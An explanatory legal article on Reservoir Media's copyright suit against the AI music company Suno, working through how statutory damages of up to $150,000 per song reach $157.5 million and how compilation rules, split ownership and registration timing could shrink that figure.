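# Statutory damages of $150,000 per song in Reservoir v. Suno and AI training suits

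## The lawsuit and how it reaches $157.5 million

*Reservoir Media Management, Inc. v. Suno, Inc.* (No. 3:26-cv-12305) is a copyright lawsuit over the music Suno used to train its AI models. The music publisher Reservoir filed it on October 21, 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Reservoir accuses Suno, whose software generates songs from written prompts, of copying 1,050 of its compositions without permission. Reservoir puts the damages on its main claim at $157.5 million.

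The $157.5 million figure is 1,050 songs multiplied by $150,000, the most that US law allows in statutory damages for the willful infringement of one work. Statutory damages let a copyright owner who wins take a sum for each infringed work, within a range set by Congress, instead of proving what the infringement cost. The figure is therefore not a calculation of Reservoir's losses or Suno's earnings. How much of it Reservoir could collect depends on questions the court has not yet begun to consider.

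### The parties and the songs

Three related companies are suing Suno: Reservoir Media Management, Inc., based in New York; its British subsidiary, Reservoir Media Management (UK) Limited; and Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. Limited, which the British subsidiary wholly owns. Their parent company trades on the Nasdaq. *Reservoir sues Suno for $157.5m over 1,050 songs in AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reservoir's 28-page complaint describes a catalog of tens of thousands of compositions and master recordings, so the songs in the suit are a small part of what it has. Reservoir says that it owns or exclusively controls the whole US copyright in each song, listed in Exhibit A, and that all of them are registered with the US Copyright Office. Both claims affect how much money it can recover, so it had good reason to pick songs for which it could make both.

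In the body of the complaint, Reservoir names some of the better-known titles, including Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now" and "Big Yellow Taxi", Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire", Madonna's "Papa Don't Preach", Billy Strayhorn's "Lush Life", Miles Davis's "So What", Glenn Miller's "In the Mood" and four songs by Evanescence.

Suno, Inc., the only defendant, is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and makes software that generates whole songs from a user's typed description. The company raised more than $400 million in 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. In September 2026 it released a model called v6, which it says it built from scratch on licensed music from partners such as Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, as Houghton reported in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*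 (2026). If so, Reservoir's complaint has less to do with what Suno sells today, but using licensed music for v6 does not cancel any damages Suno owes for copies it made for earlier models.

### What Reservoir alleges and what it wants

The complaint has three counts. The $157.5 million comes from the first, direct copyright infringement. The other two, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), concern bypassing technical protections and removing the information that identifies a song and its owner.

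Reservoir relies largely on inference to argue that Suno copied its songs. In an earlier case, Suno described its training data as including "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on the open Internet". Because its songs are on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and other large services, Reservoir concludes that their presence in Suno's training sets is a "near certainty". In the same sentence, Suno said that it respected paywalls and passwords, but Reservoir alleges that it did not, as Rijo points out.

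A hacker obtained some of Suno's source code, and the news site 404 Media reported on it in July 2026. Citing that report, Reservoir alleges that Suno scraped millions of songs and lyrics from YouTube Music, Deezer and the lyrics site Genius, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir* (2026). Suno allegedly did this through proxy services from the data company Bright Data, which route requests through other computers so that a website cannot easily tell that they come from one customer.

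The inference is strong for "Ring of Fire" but weaker for the obscure titles that a list of 1,050 songs is likely to contain, and Reservoir will want to see the files for those. PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026), an item from a news service on AI copyright cases, reports that Reservoir's other requests include an accounting of all the training data and scraping.

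Reservoir also wants an injunction and a court order to impound or destroy unauthorized copies of its songs, which it says include any copies in training datasets and in model weights, the numbers that a model adjusts during training and then runs on. The publisher Round Hill Music asked for impoundment of weights in its own suit against Suno two months earlier, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. Under section 503(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a court can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives" and other articles from which someone could reproduce them. Reservoir would have to show that a set of weights either contains copies of its songs or is one of those other articles. A destruction order might then hurt Suno more than the damages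 would, at least if it covered a model still in use.

### Where the case stands

The case has barely started. Suno had not responded when PayAuthors wrote about it on October 22, and by early December no answer, motion to dismiss or transfer to another court was publicly known. All of Reservoir's claims about Suno's conduct in this case are therefore still allegations.

Suno will probably raise the defenses it has already raised elsewhere. Record companies belonging to Universal and Sony have two suits against it in federal court in Massachusetts, one from June 2024 over 560 recordings and one from September 2026 over 60,202 more. In its October answer to the later suit, Suno admitted that it built its models by showing a program millions of recordings and that it took training audio from YouTube, as PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) sets out. It pleaded fair use,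 the defense that makes some unlicensed copying lawful, and copyright misuse, an argument that the owners are claiming more than copyright law gives them.

On October 30, Suno asked the Massachusetts court to pause the second suit until the judge has ruled on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that the motions that could decide the first case without a trial are due on June 22, 2027. Suno could make the same request in California. A Massachusetts ruling would not bind the California court as precedent, but the judge there might well prefer to wait for it. In that case, the parties would not argue over damages for Reservoir's songs until the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

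In August 2026, Round Hill and Gerencia 360 Music, a regional Mexican label, sued Suno in the court where Reservoir later filed. Their lawyer, Richard Busch of Nashville, also signed Reservoir's complaint. Judge Rita Lin has the Round Hill and Gerencia 360 cases. The two companies had also sued Bright Data but dropped it on October 19 without giving a reason, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026). Reservoir sued Suno two days later and did not name Bright Data as a defendant, although the company features prominently in its account of the scraping. The same day, Reservoir separately sued the AI company Anthropic over 853 compositions, as PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026) reports.

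### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song usually carries two copyrights. One covers the musical composition, meaning the melody, harmony and lyrics. The other covers the sound recording, which is one recorded performance of that composition. For example, June Carter and Merle Kilgore wrote the composition "Ring of Fire". Johnny Cash's 1963 hit is one sound recording of it, and each later cover version is another. Publishers usually control compositions, and record labels usually control recordings.

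Reservoir has both kinds of rights in its catalog, but all 1,050 works in Exhibit A are compositions. An audio file of Cash's record contains both the composition and the performance, so a company that copies the file copies both, and the publisher and the label can each sue.

Reservoir can prove copying more easily because it is suing over compositions. A label has to show that Suno copied its particular recording, while Reservoir only has to show that Suno copied some recording of the song, and a standard like "In the Mood" has a great many. Copying a page of lyrics from Genius might also be enough, since the words are part of the composition.

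Suno has itself relied on the distinction. In their first suit, the labels pointed to Suno outputs that resembled Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* recounts Suno's reply that countless other recordings share the song's composition, whose owners, BMG Rights Management and Music Services, were not among the plaintiffs. Suno can't use that defense against a publisher suing over its own compositions.

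### The choice of remedy

A copyright owner who proves infringement can choose between two kinds of money under section 504.

One option is actual damages and profits, which have no fixed maximum. The owner recovers the loss it can prove, plus any of the infringer's profits from the infringement that the loss does not already account for. To establish those profits, the owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer then has to prove its expenses and whatever part of the profit came from something other than the copyrighted work.

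The other is statutory damages, which have a fixed range per work and require no proof of loss. The owner can choose between the two at any time before final judgment. Reservoir could therefore present its evidence about lost license fees and Suno's revenue, see how it fares, and decide late in the trial. Its complaint keeps both options open by asking for either actual damages and profits or statutory damages.

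A rough calculation suggests why the per-song figure, rather than a share of Suno's profits, got the headlines. Suno says that it trained on millions of recordings. If the total was two million, a low reading of that statement, and if every recording contributed equally to Suno's profits and each of Reservoir's songs appeared once, Reservoir's share would be about 0.05%. Suno would need profits of $300 billion for that share to be worth $157.5 million. Courts don't have to divide profits equally, and popular songs may appear in the data many times, so the real share could be a good deal larger, but it would have to be several orders of magnitude larger to matter here.

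Lost license fees might be a better basis for actual damages. Reservoir cites Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe as evidence that a market for training licenses exists. But it would still have to prove what a license for these 1,050 songs was worth, and $150,000 per song would be a high price for permission to train on one composition among millions.

### The ranges in section 504(c)

The award for ordinary infringement ranges from $750 to $30,000 per work, "as the court considers just". One award covers all of a defendant's infringements of a work in the lawsuit. Suno would owe a single award for the composition "Both Sides Now" whether it copied it once or ten thousand times across several models.

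If the owner proves that the defendant infringed willfully, meaning knowingly or with reckless disregard of the owner's rights, the maximum rises to $150,000 per work. The law permits a higher award for willful infringement but does not require one, and the minimum remains $750 per work.

The award can also be as low as $200 per work if the infringer proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing. If Reservoir does not prove that Suno infringed willfully, and Suno does not prove that it infringed innocently, the ordinary range applies.

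Section 504(c) also requires a court to waive all statutory damages for certain infringers who reasonably believed that their copying was fair use. The waiver covers only nonprofit schools, libraries and archives, their employees, and public broadcasters, so a venture-backed AI company cannot use it.

The 1976 act set the ordinary range at $250 to $10,000 per work and the willful maximum at $50,000. Congress doubled those figures in 1988 and raised them by 50 percent in 1999, to their present levels. Reservoir's 1,050 songs would have come to $52.5 million at the 1976 maximum and $105 million at the 1988 maximum. The committee report on the provision illustrates the multiplication with a defendant who infringed three works, and the rule has no separate scale for one who infringed a thousand.

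### The arithmetic for 1,050 songs

If all 1,050 compositions qualify and each counts as one work, the totals are as follows.

| Level of award | Per work | 1,050 works |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minimum if Suno proves innocence | $200 | $210,000 |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $787,500 |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $31.5 million |
| Maximum if Reservoir proves willfulness | $150,000 | $157.5 million |

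The largest possible total is 750 times the smallest, for the same songs and the same copying. Without proof of willfulness, Reservoir could get at most $31.5 million in statutory damages, a fifth of the headline figure. With that proof, the award could be anywhere from $787,500 to $157.5 million, and the statute gives no formula for choosing an amount within that range.

Reservoir values the two DMCA counts at $2.625 million for getting around protections ($2,500 for each of the 1,050 songs) and $26.25 million for removing copyright information ($25,000 per song). Adding these to the copyright claim gives $186.375 million, which is why press reports describe a suit for about $186 million. The copyright claim is roughly 85 percent of that total.

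Reservoir asks for "up to" $150,000 per work, so $157.5 million is the most it could receive in statutory damages on the copyright count, and it has not committed itself to showing that each song warrants the full amount. Reservoir could recover more on that count if it somehow proved actual damages and profits above that figure and chose those instead, and section 505 allows a court to award attorney's fees to whichever side wins. For practical purposes, though, $157.5 million is the most Reservoir can hope for on copyright infringement.

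To get there, all of the following would have to be true:

- Suno copied every one of the 1,050 compositions.
- Reservoir owns or exclusively controls the US copyright in each of them.
- Each composition counts as a work of its own, and none of them shares an award with others as part of a compilation such as an album.
- Reservoir, or an earlier owner, registered each composition early enough for it to qualify for statutory damages.
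- Suno's copying was not fair use.
- Reservoir proves that Suno infringed willfully.
- Reservoir chooses statutory damages before final judgment.
- The jury awards the full $150,000 for every composition, and the courts leave the verdict standing.

Some of these can fail for only part of the list. If a hundred songs turned out to have late registrations, Reservoir's maximum would drop by $15 million, to $142.5 million. A fair use ruling that covered all of Suno's copying would reduce damages on the copyright count to zero, regardless of the number of songs or the quality of their paperwork.

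## What counts as one work

Reservoir's multiplier of 1,050 is the number of works, not of copies, models or outputs. It could end up lower, because an album or other compilation can count as a single work.

### Copies, models and outputs

Section 504(c) provides for one award "for all infringements involved in the action, with respect to any one work". The House Judiciary Committee explained in its 1976 report, reprinted in the United States Code's *Remedies for infringement* (2004), that someone who infringes one work owes a single amount "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved in the action", whether those acts were isolated or part of a series.

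*Amount of Damages Depends on Number of Works* recounts that under the Copyright Act of 1909, which Congress was replacing, two separate infringements of one work could support two claims for minimum damages. In 1961 the Copyright Office proposed a single award for everything in a lawsuit, but it changed this to one award per work after copyright owners objected. At today's rates, the 1961 proposal would have capped Reservoir's claim at $150,000 for all 1,050 songs. Under a rule that counted copies, the cap would have depended on how many times Suno's engineers duplicated their files.

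Suppose that Suno downloaded Johnny Cash's recording of "Ring of Fire" from YouTube Music, took a cover version from Deezer and scraped the lyrics from Genius. It then trained four models on this material, and users generated a thousand songs that echo the melody. Even if Reservoir proved all of this, it would get only one award for the composition. Evidence of so much copying might persuade a jury to choose a higher amount within the range, but the award could not exceed $150,000.

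The extra copies are still useful to Reservoir because each gives it another way to prove infringement. For example, if a court decided that the training copies were fair use but one of the outputs was not, that output would be enough for an award.

Cover versions don't add awards either. In *MCS Music America v. Yahoo*, publishers wanted a separate award for each of 308 recordings of the 215 compositions they controlled. Eight labels had each released a version of one song, "Christmas in the Trenches". The court limited the publishers to 215 awards, according to the National Law Review's *Court Limits Copyright Statutory Damages*. By the same reasoning, Reservoir would get one award for "In the Mood", no matter how many bands' recordings of it Suno copied.

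The number of awards per work can depend on the number of defendants. Two companies that are jointly liable for infringing a work share one award, but if they infringe it independently, each owes a separate award. If Reservoir had sued the data company Bright Data as well as Suno, it could have asked for a second award per song. But it would have had to show that Bright Data committed infringements of its own, and didn't just help Suno make the copies for which Suno was already liable.

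### New models and later lawsuits

Training a new model usually involves copying the dataset again, at least onto the machines that do the training. A copyright owner can therefore argue that each new model is a fresh infringement. The labels make a related argument in their second suit against Suno, alleging that it found a roundabout way to train even its v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

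Within one lawsuit, this argument can't increase the number of awards. A song that Suno copied for five models is still one work. If Suno had added new songs to its dataset for the fifth model, those songs would count as additional works.

An award of statutory damages covers the infringements "involved in the action", so it does not cover copying that has not yet happened. If Reservoir won this case and Suno then copied the same 1,050 songs to train another model, Reservoir could sue again and ask for up to another $157.5 million. Suno would also find it hard to deny that the second infringement was willful, because it would have just lost a case about the first.

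Reservoir would be less likely to succeed if it brought two suits over copying that had already happened, because courts generally don't let a plaintiff split one claim to collect twice. The labels aren't attempting this with their two suits against Suno, which cover different recordings. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the labels wanted to add 60,202 recordings to the first case, but the judge indicated that these belonged in a parallel one.

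Copyright owners have three years to sue after a claim arises. An owner who waited too long to sue over an early model might still be in time to sue over the copying done for a later one, and could then recover an award that would otherwise have been lost.

### When an album counts as one work

For purposes of statutory damages, "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". A compilation is a collection of existing material selected or arranged with enough originality to make the collection itself a work of authorship. An album normally qualifies, because someone chose the tracks and put them in order. Courts disagree about whether copying an album's tracks counts as infringing one work or several.

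In New York, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit looks at how the owner issued the songs. The leading case concerned two albums of ten songs each, *Songs for Dogs* and *Songs for Cats*, which two songwriters had released on their own label. A company called Media Right passed the albums to Orchard, a music wholesaler that sold digital copies without permission.

In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc.* (2010), the songwriters wanted forty awards, one for each of the twenty songs against each of the two companies. Judge Kimba Wood upheld four, one per album from each company, for a total of $2,400. Forty awards at the same rates would have come to $24,000.

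Because customers had been able to buy the songs individually, the songwriters argued that each was a separate work. Wood replied that Congress had made no exception for parts of a compilation that have independent economic value. She based her decision on the songwriters' own choice to issue albums. She contrasted this with *WB Music Corp. v. RTV Communication Group*, in which the owners could recover for each of thirteen songs because they had issued them separately and the defendant had put them on an album.

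The Second Circuit later relaxed the rule in *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), allowing separate awards for songs that the owners had issued as singles, even if the songs were also on albums. Labels now offer almost every track individually on streaming services. If a court treats that as issuing each track separately, few recent albums would still count as one work under the Second Circuit's approach.

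In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, interpreted the provision more strictly in *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications*. Record companies had won damages from Grande, an internet provider, because its subscribers shared 1,403 recordings. The trial court had counted each recording as a separate work. The appeals court held that recordings from the same album should share one award, even if customers could buy them separately. It cited the companies' registration certificates, many of which gave an album's name as the title of the work or described the work as a compilation.

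Grande argued that the correct count was 662 works, which would have reduced the damages from about $47 million to about $22 million. The court didn't adopt that number and ordered a new trial on damages.

That trial may never happen. On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court vacated the judgment in *Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated* (2026) and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Cox v. Sony*, which concerned an internet provider's liability for its subscribers' infringement. The justices did not reject the ruling on albums, but that ruling is no longer binding precedent. In its *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision* (2026), filed in July, Grande asked the Fifth Circuit to rule for it outright. If the court agrees, it will have no reason to revisit the question of albums.

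### The test in California

The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the California court that has Reservoir's case. They are considerably better for Reservoir than *Bryant* or *Grande*.

The earlier of the two main decisions is *Columbia Pictures Television v. Krypton Broadcasting* (1997). Petersen recounts in *Columbia Pictures Television v. Krypton Broadcasting of Birmingham, Inc.* that Columbia had licensed several television series to three stations, which fell behind on their payments and kept broadcasting the shows after Columbia tried to end the licenses. The Ninth Circuit counted each episode as a separate work because it had independent economic value. The Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later on other grounds.

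The more recent decision, *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2023), concerned 2,700 photographs of homes that the property website Zillow had used without permission. Their owner, VHT, kept them in a database that it had registered as a compilation, so Zillow argued that it owed only one award. Judge Margaret McKeown rejected that argument. VHT had licensed the photographs by the image or by the property, and Zillow had picked them for what they showed. Zillow hadn't copied the database's selection or arrangement. VHT received about $1.9 million, but could have received at most $30,000 if the photographs had counted as one work.

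The Ninth Circuit treats independent economic value and the form of registration as relevant but not decisive. McKeown wrote that economic value "informs our analysis", but that the statutory definition of a compilation controls. She focused on which work the defendant had infringed, and Zillow had infringed the photographs, not the database.

The Fifth Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Grande* because it thought a song on an album cannot be part of "one work" and also earn its own award. That is the more natural reading of the sentence taken alone, but it means that an owner can lose awards by including songs on an album, even if the infringer copied them from somewhere else. McKeown's reading avoids this, but the compilation rule would then cover fewer cases. It would still apply if someone copied a collection as a collection, or if the individual parts had no real value alone. In *Walt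 Disney Co. v. Powell*, for instance, the D.C. Circuit refused to make separate awards for pictures of Mickey and Minnie Mouse in different poses.

Suno might ask to move the case to Massachusetts, but that probably wouldn't help it on this point, because the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, also uses the independent-value test. In *Gamma Audio & Video v. Ean-Chea*, the court allowed an award for each episode of a television series released on videotape as a complete set, because people could rent and watch the episodes separately.

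### Compositions on albums

Reservoir has a further advantage because it is suing over compositions. The record label, not the publisher, usually assembles an album. A publisher licenses songs individually to whoever wants to record them, and the same song can appear on hundreds of albums by different artists. "Both Sides Now" and "Big Yellow Taxi" first appeared on different Joni Mitchell albums, but both are on her 1996 collection *Hits*. It would be strange to count the two compositions as one work because of that collection, when each has been licensed separately for decades.

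Suno's best reply might come from *WB Music*, where the Second Circuit asked whether the owner had authorized a compilation. A publisher that licenses ten songs to a label for an album has arguably authorized a compilation. This argument would be strongest for ten songs that a band wrote together, released together and never issued in any other form. But the Ninth Circuit has looked at what the defendant took, which would still be a problem for Suno.

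The evidence so far suggests that Suno collected songs individually. According to Music Business Worldwide, Round Hill's complaint describes a dataset in Suno's leaked code with more than two million clips from YouTube Music and 113,879 hours of audio. The clips therefore average at most about three and a half minutes, roughly the length of a song. If Suno trained on separate tracks and ignored their order on the album, it copied songs much as Zillow copied photographs.

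How the independent-value test applies to songs is somewhat uncertain, because *VHT* was about photographs and *Krypton* was about television. In *Bryant* (2010), Wood noted that none of the circuits using the test had applied it to a music album. Songs still seem an easier case than television episodes, since people routinely buy, play and license songs one at a time.

### How much the count could change the total

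If the court counted every ten songs as one compilation, Reservoir's 1,050 songs would become 105 works. The maximum statutory damages for willful infringement would fall from $157.5 million to $15.75 million. The table also shows the effect of grouping only some of the songs.

| Songs grouped in tens | Works counted | Maximum without willfulness | Maximum with willfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,050 | $31.5 million | $157.5 million |
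| 100 | 960 | $28.8 million | $144 million |
| 500 | 600 | $18 million | $90 million |
| All | 105 | $3.15 million | $15.75 million |

The last row is very unlikely because it would require both a version of the album rule that California courts don't follow and a list made up of complete albums or similar groups of ten songs. Two songs from the same album would reduce Reservoir's total by only one award. The list draws on Mitchell, Cash, Madonna, Miles Davis and Glenn Miller, so it probably contains many songs that are the only one from their album.

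Grande's own estimate gives a more realistic bad outcome for Reservoir. It would have reduced 1,403 recordings to 662 works, a little under half. The same proportion would leave Reservoir with about 495 works and a maximum award of about $74 million. A publisher's list may shrink less than this, because record companies often sue over several tracks from one album.

Suno would also need evidence of which songs were released on the same albums. In *Cox*, the Fourth Circuit declined to reduce the number of works partly because the internet provider hadn't identified such evidence. The Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), but someone still has to match the songs to the albums before a court can group them.

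### One recording, two owners

If different companies own the composition and the sound recording in one audio file, can each company get an award?

Federal courts in New York have given conflicting answers. In *Teevee Toons v. MP3.com*, the court allowed separate awards when the two copyrights had different owners. In *Capitol Records, Inc. v. MP3Tunes, LLC* (2014), Judge William Pauley refused to follow that ruling and held that the two owners must share one award.

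Pauley's conclusion fits the statutory rule on derivative works, which are works based on earlier ones. A sound recording is a derivative work of the composition it records, and all the parts of a derivative work count as one work. Pauley also saw no reason for the total to depend on the number of owners. If it did, a company that owned both copyrights could increase the damages by licensing one of them. He borrowed a comparison from the copyright scholar William Patry, in which a publisher who pirates an anthology of poems owes one award, however many poets are in it.

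Pauley's ruling doesn't bind a court in California, and music publishers have argued for separate awards. The Ninth Circuit's approach gives them some support, since a composition has value apart from any one recording of it. But the publishers would have to explain why the statute's sentence on derivative works doesn't apply.

Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media* reports that Poseidon, a company behind the duo the American Dollar, is asking for up to $150,000 for each work that Suno infringed. For any song where Poseidon owns both copyrights and proves that Suno infringed both, it will probably get one award for the pair. Separate registrations wouldn't change that, because the House committee said that multiple registrations do not multiply the damages.

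Reservoir has avoided most of this by suing only over compositions. No record label is a plaintiff in its case, so it has nobody to share an award with. Adding its own recordings of the same songs would probably have gained Reservoir little in statutory damages, and would have given Suno another argument about double counting.

The harder problem arises if a label sues separately over the recording. Sony's Columbia label released Cash's "Ring of Fire", and Sony is suing Suno in Massachusetts. If that recording is on the labels' list, Suno could in principle owe $150,000 to Reservoir in California and another $150,000 to Sony for copying the same file. Suno could argue that the second court should take the first award into account. But section 504(c) limits awards within one action, and Pauley was dividing damages between plaintiffs in the same case.

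### Why Reservoir claims the whole of each song

Many songs have several writers, and each writer may have a different publisher. "Ring of Fire" has two writers, so two companies could each have owned half of it, but they would not have been entitled to separate awards in one lawsuit. The House committee ruled out multiplying damages by the number of owners, noting that one act can infringe the rights of several owners in a single work.

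A publisher that owns half of a song therefore risks a dispute over how much of the award belongs to it. Reservoir tries to avoid that dispute by pleading, in the words Rijo quotes, that it "owns 100 percent or exclusively controls" the US copyright in every composition on its list. "Exclusively controls" presumably covers songs whose writers kept some ownership but gave Reservoir exclusive authority over them.

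Complete control also protects Reservoir from the possible defense that a co-owner licensed the song. A co-owner of a US copyright can usually grant a nonexclusive license without the other owners' consent. Suno has a licensing deal with BMG. If BMG owned a share of one of Reservoir's songs, Suno could argue that the deal covered that song, at least for copying after BMG signed the deal.

Suno can challenge Reservoir's claim to each of the 1,050 songs, and some of the relevant contracts will be very old. If Reservoir owned only a share of each of 50 songs, $7.5 million of its maximum would be open to dispute. The parties may be able to resolve most ownership questions without taking every contract to a jury. In *Grande*, the trial judge decided before trial that the record companies owned all 1,403 recordings, and told the jurors they did not need to consider the question.

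## Registration and timing: which songs qualify

Reservoir says that all 1,050 compositions are registered with the US Copyright Office. Registration is enough to bring a lawsuit, but statutory damages also depend on when each registration took effect. A song registered too late does not count toward the $157.5 million, even if Reservoir proves that Suno copied it.

### What registration does

A song has copyright as soon as someone writes it down or records it. Registration is optional. To register, the owner sends the Copyright Office an application, a fee and a copy of the work, and the Office issues a certificate. Three sections of the statute, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 4*, give owners reasons to register.

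Under section 411(a), the owner of a US work can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), a news organization sued a website after applying to register its articles but before the Office had acted. Some lower courts had allowed such suits. All nine Supreme Court justices held that the owner must wait for the Office's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *When Can Copyright Holders Sue* (2019). Once the work is registered, the owner can also recover for earlier infringement, so under this section a late registration only delays the case.

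Under section 410(c), if the owner registered within five years of first publication, the court presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the registration certificate are true, unless the defendant shows otherwise. For a later registration, the judge decides how much weight to give the certificate. Even with the presumption, Reservoir needs the contracts that trace ownership from the earlier publisher to itself, because the certificate for a song it bought will usually name that publisher.

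Section 412 affects the $157.5 million because it denies statutory damages and attorney's fees to an owner who registered too late. Such an owner can still get an injunction, actual damages and the infringer's profits.

### The test for statutory damages

For a published song, the test takes three dates and a comparison:

1. Find the date of first publication, when someone first sold copies of the song to the public or offered them for sale. The Copyright Office does not treat streaming alone as publication, though most commercial songs are also on sale as downloads.
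2. Find the effective date of registration. This is the day the Office had received an acceptable application, fee and copy of the work, even if it took months to issue the certificate.
3. Find the date on which the defendant began to infringe the song.
4. If the registration took effect before the infringement began, the song qualifies. If not, it qualifies only if the infringement began after publication and the owner registered within three months of publication.

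The table applies the test to five imaginary songs.

| First published | Registration took effect | Suno first copied it | Statutory damages available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1986 | July 1, 2023 | Yes |
| May 1, 2023 | July 20, 2023 | July 1, 2023 | Yes, because of the three-month period |
| May 1, 2023 | September 1, 2023 | July 1, 2023 | No |
| May 1, 2023 | September 1, 2023 | March 1, 2024 | Yes |
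| 2015 | September 1, 2023 | July 1, 2023 | No |

The only difference between the second and third songs is that one owner filed six weeks after the other. The earlier filer could receive up to $150,000, while the later filer could receive no statutory damages. Judges have no general power to excuse a delay because it was short or had a good reason. Patry (2008) called the section "unrelenting" and noted that owners had tried unsuccessfully to get around it for as long as it had existed.

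The three-month period doesn't cover copying that begins before a song's release. If Suno copied a leaked demo before the release, the owner qualifies for statutory damages only if they had registered the demo before Suno copied it. Congress later added preregistration for works that are likely to leak, but the owner must preregister before the infringement begins and complete a full registration soon after publication.

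### Foreign songs and British owners

Two of the three companies suing Suno are British, but they are still subject to section 411(a), which requires a "United States work" to be registered before its owner can sue. Whether a song is a United States work depends mainly on where it was first published, not on who owns it now. A British company that buys a song first published in New York therefore needs a registration before suing. A song released in the United States and Britain on the same day is normally a US work too, which covers a lot of recent music.

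The owner of a song first published only in Britain can sue in an American court without registering it, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, doesn't let member countries make foreign authors complete formalities before enforcing their rights.

Section 412 has no exception for foreign works. In *Football Association Premier League v. YouTube* (2009), Judge Louis Stanton of the federal court in New York refused to allow statutory damages for foreign works whose owners had not registered them in time, apart from certain live broadcasts. A British publisher with an unregistered British song could therefore sue Suno, but could not ask for $150,000. A court in California would probably read section 412 as Stanton did, because it covers "any action under this title", although it is odd for a treaty to protect the right to sue and not the remedy that makes suing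 worthwhile.

### The registered and unregistered works in Gerencia's suit

Gerencia 360 Music sued Suno on August 31, 2026, over 444 registered works and 730 unregistered ones. Its lawyers, who also represent Reservoir, listed the registered works in Exhibit A and the unregistered works in Exhibit B. Gerencia 360 Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) uses the two lists in its claims against Suno as follows.

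| Claim | Registered works | Unregistered works | Amount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copyright infringement, at $150,000 | 444 | 0 | $66.6 million |
| Bypassing protections, at $2,500 | 444 | 730 | $2.935 million |
| Removing copyright information, at $25,000 | 444 | 730 | $29.35 million |

The 730 unregistered works appear only in the two DMCA claims. Section 412 restricts statutory damages under section 504, but the DMCA has its own damages provision, so Gerencia can seek statutory damages under the DMCA without having registered any works.

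If Gerencia had registered those 730 works in time, it could have asked for another $109.5 million for copyright infringement. Registering them would have cost $47,450 at $65 each, the standard fee the Copyright Office set in 2020 for an online application. It might have cost much less, because the Office lets owners register up to twenty songs from an album together.

Gerencia could still register the 730 works and add them to its copyright claim. But for any copying that Suno had already begun, it could recover only actual damages and profits.

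Even the 444 registered works may not qualify. Gerencia alleges that it registered all of them before the infringement. It says that Suno became widely available with version 3 on March 24, 2024, but not when Suno copied the works. Suno must have copied its training data before it released the model. If Gerencia registered a song in early 2024, the registration may have come before the release but after the copying, and eligibility under section 412 depends on when the copying happened.

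Reservoir's suit has no equivalent of Exhibit B, presumably because Reservoir left out songs with missing or late paperwork.

### When the infringement began

Suppose Suno copied a song in 2023, the publisher registered it in 2024, and Suno copied it again in 2025 to train another model. Can the publisher get statutory damages for the 2025 copy?

In the Ninth Circuit's main precedent, *Derek Andrew, Inc. v. Poof Apparel Corporation* (2008), Derek Andrew accused Poof, a rival clothing company, of copying the tag that hangs from its new clothes. Derek Andrew registered its copyright about a month after Poof started using the copied tags and nearly two years after first publishing its own, according to Filewrapper's *Ninth Circuit* (2008). Poof kept using the tags after the registration, and the trial court awarded $15,000 in statutory damages.

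The Ninth Circuit reversed the award. Judge Otis Wright wrote that "a series of ongoing infringements of the same kind" counts as one continuing infringement that begins with the first act. Each new shipment of tagged clothes was therefore part of an infringement that had started before Derek Andrew registered. Four other federal appeals courts had already adopted the same rule, and courts in California still apply it.

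The rule favors Suno if it copied songs early, because the earlier it first copied a song, the more likely it did so before the owner registered it. Suno could therefore try to prove that it copied some of Reservoir's songs earlier than Reservoir thinks.

There is little public evidence of when Suno first copied each song. Suno launched an early test version in 2023, according to the *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025), which independent musicians filed in another lawsuit. Suno needed training audio before that, so the first copying presumably took place in 2023 or earlier. It released version 3 in March 2024, version 5.5 in March 2026 and version 6 in September 2026. These release dates don't show when Suno first copied a particular song, and it can't have copied a song released in 2025 to build the 2023 test version. Reservoir will need Suno's download records, or at least the dates of Suno's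 datasets.

The date also depends on who copied the song. Reservoir is suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Anthropic's copying has its own starting date for each song. If Anthropic copied a song's lyrics in 2021, the publisher registered the song in 2022, and Suno copied it in 2023, the publisher could get statutory damages from Suno but not from Anthropic.

### Whether training a new model restarts the clock

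No court appears to have decided how section 412 applies when a company trains a series of models on the same works. The class definition in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, required that a book be registered before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication, but that class concerned books from pirate libraries, not repeated training.

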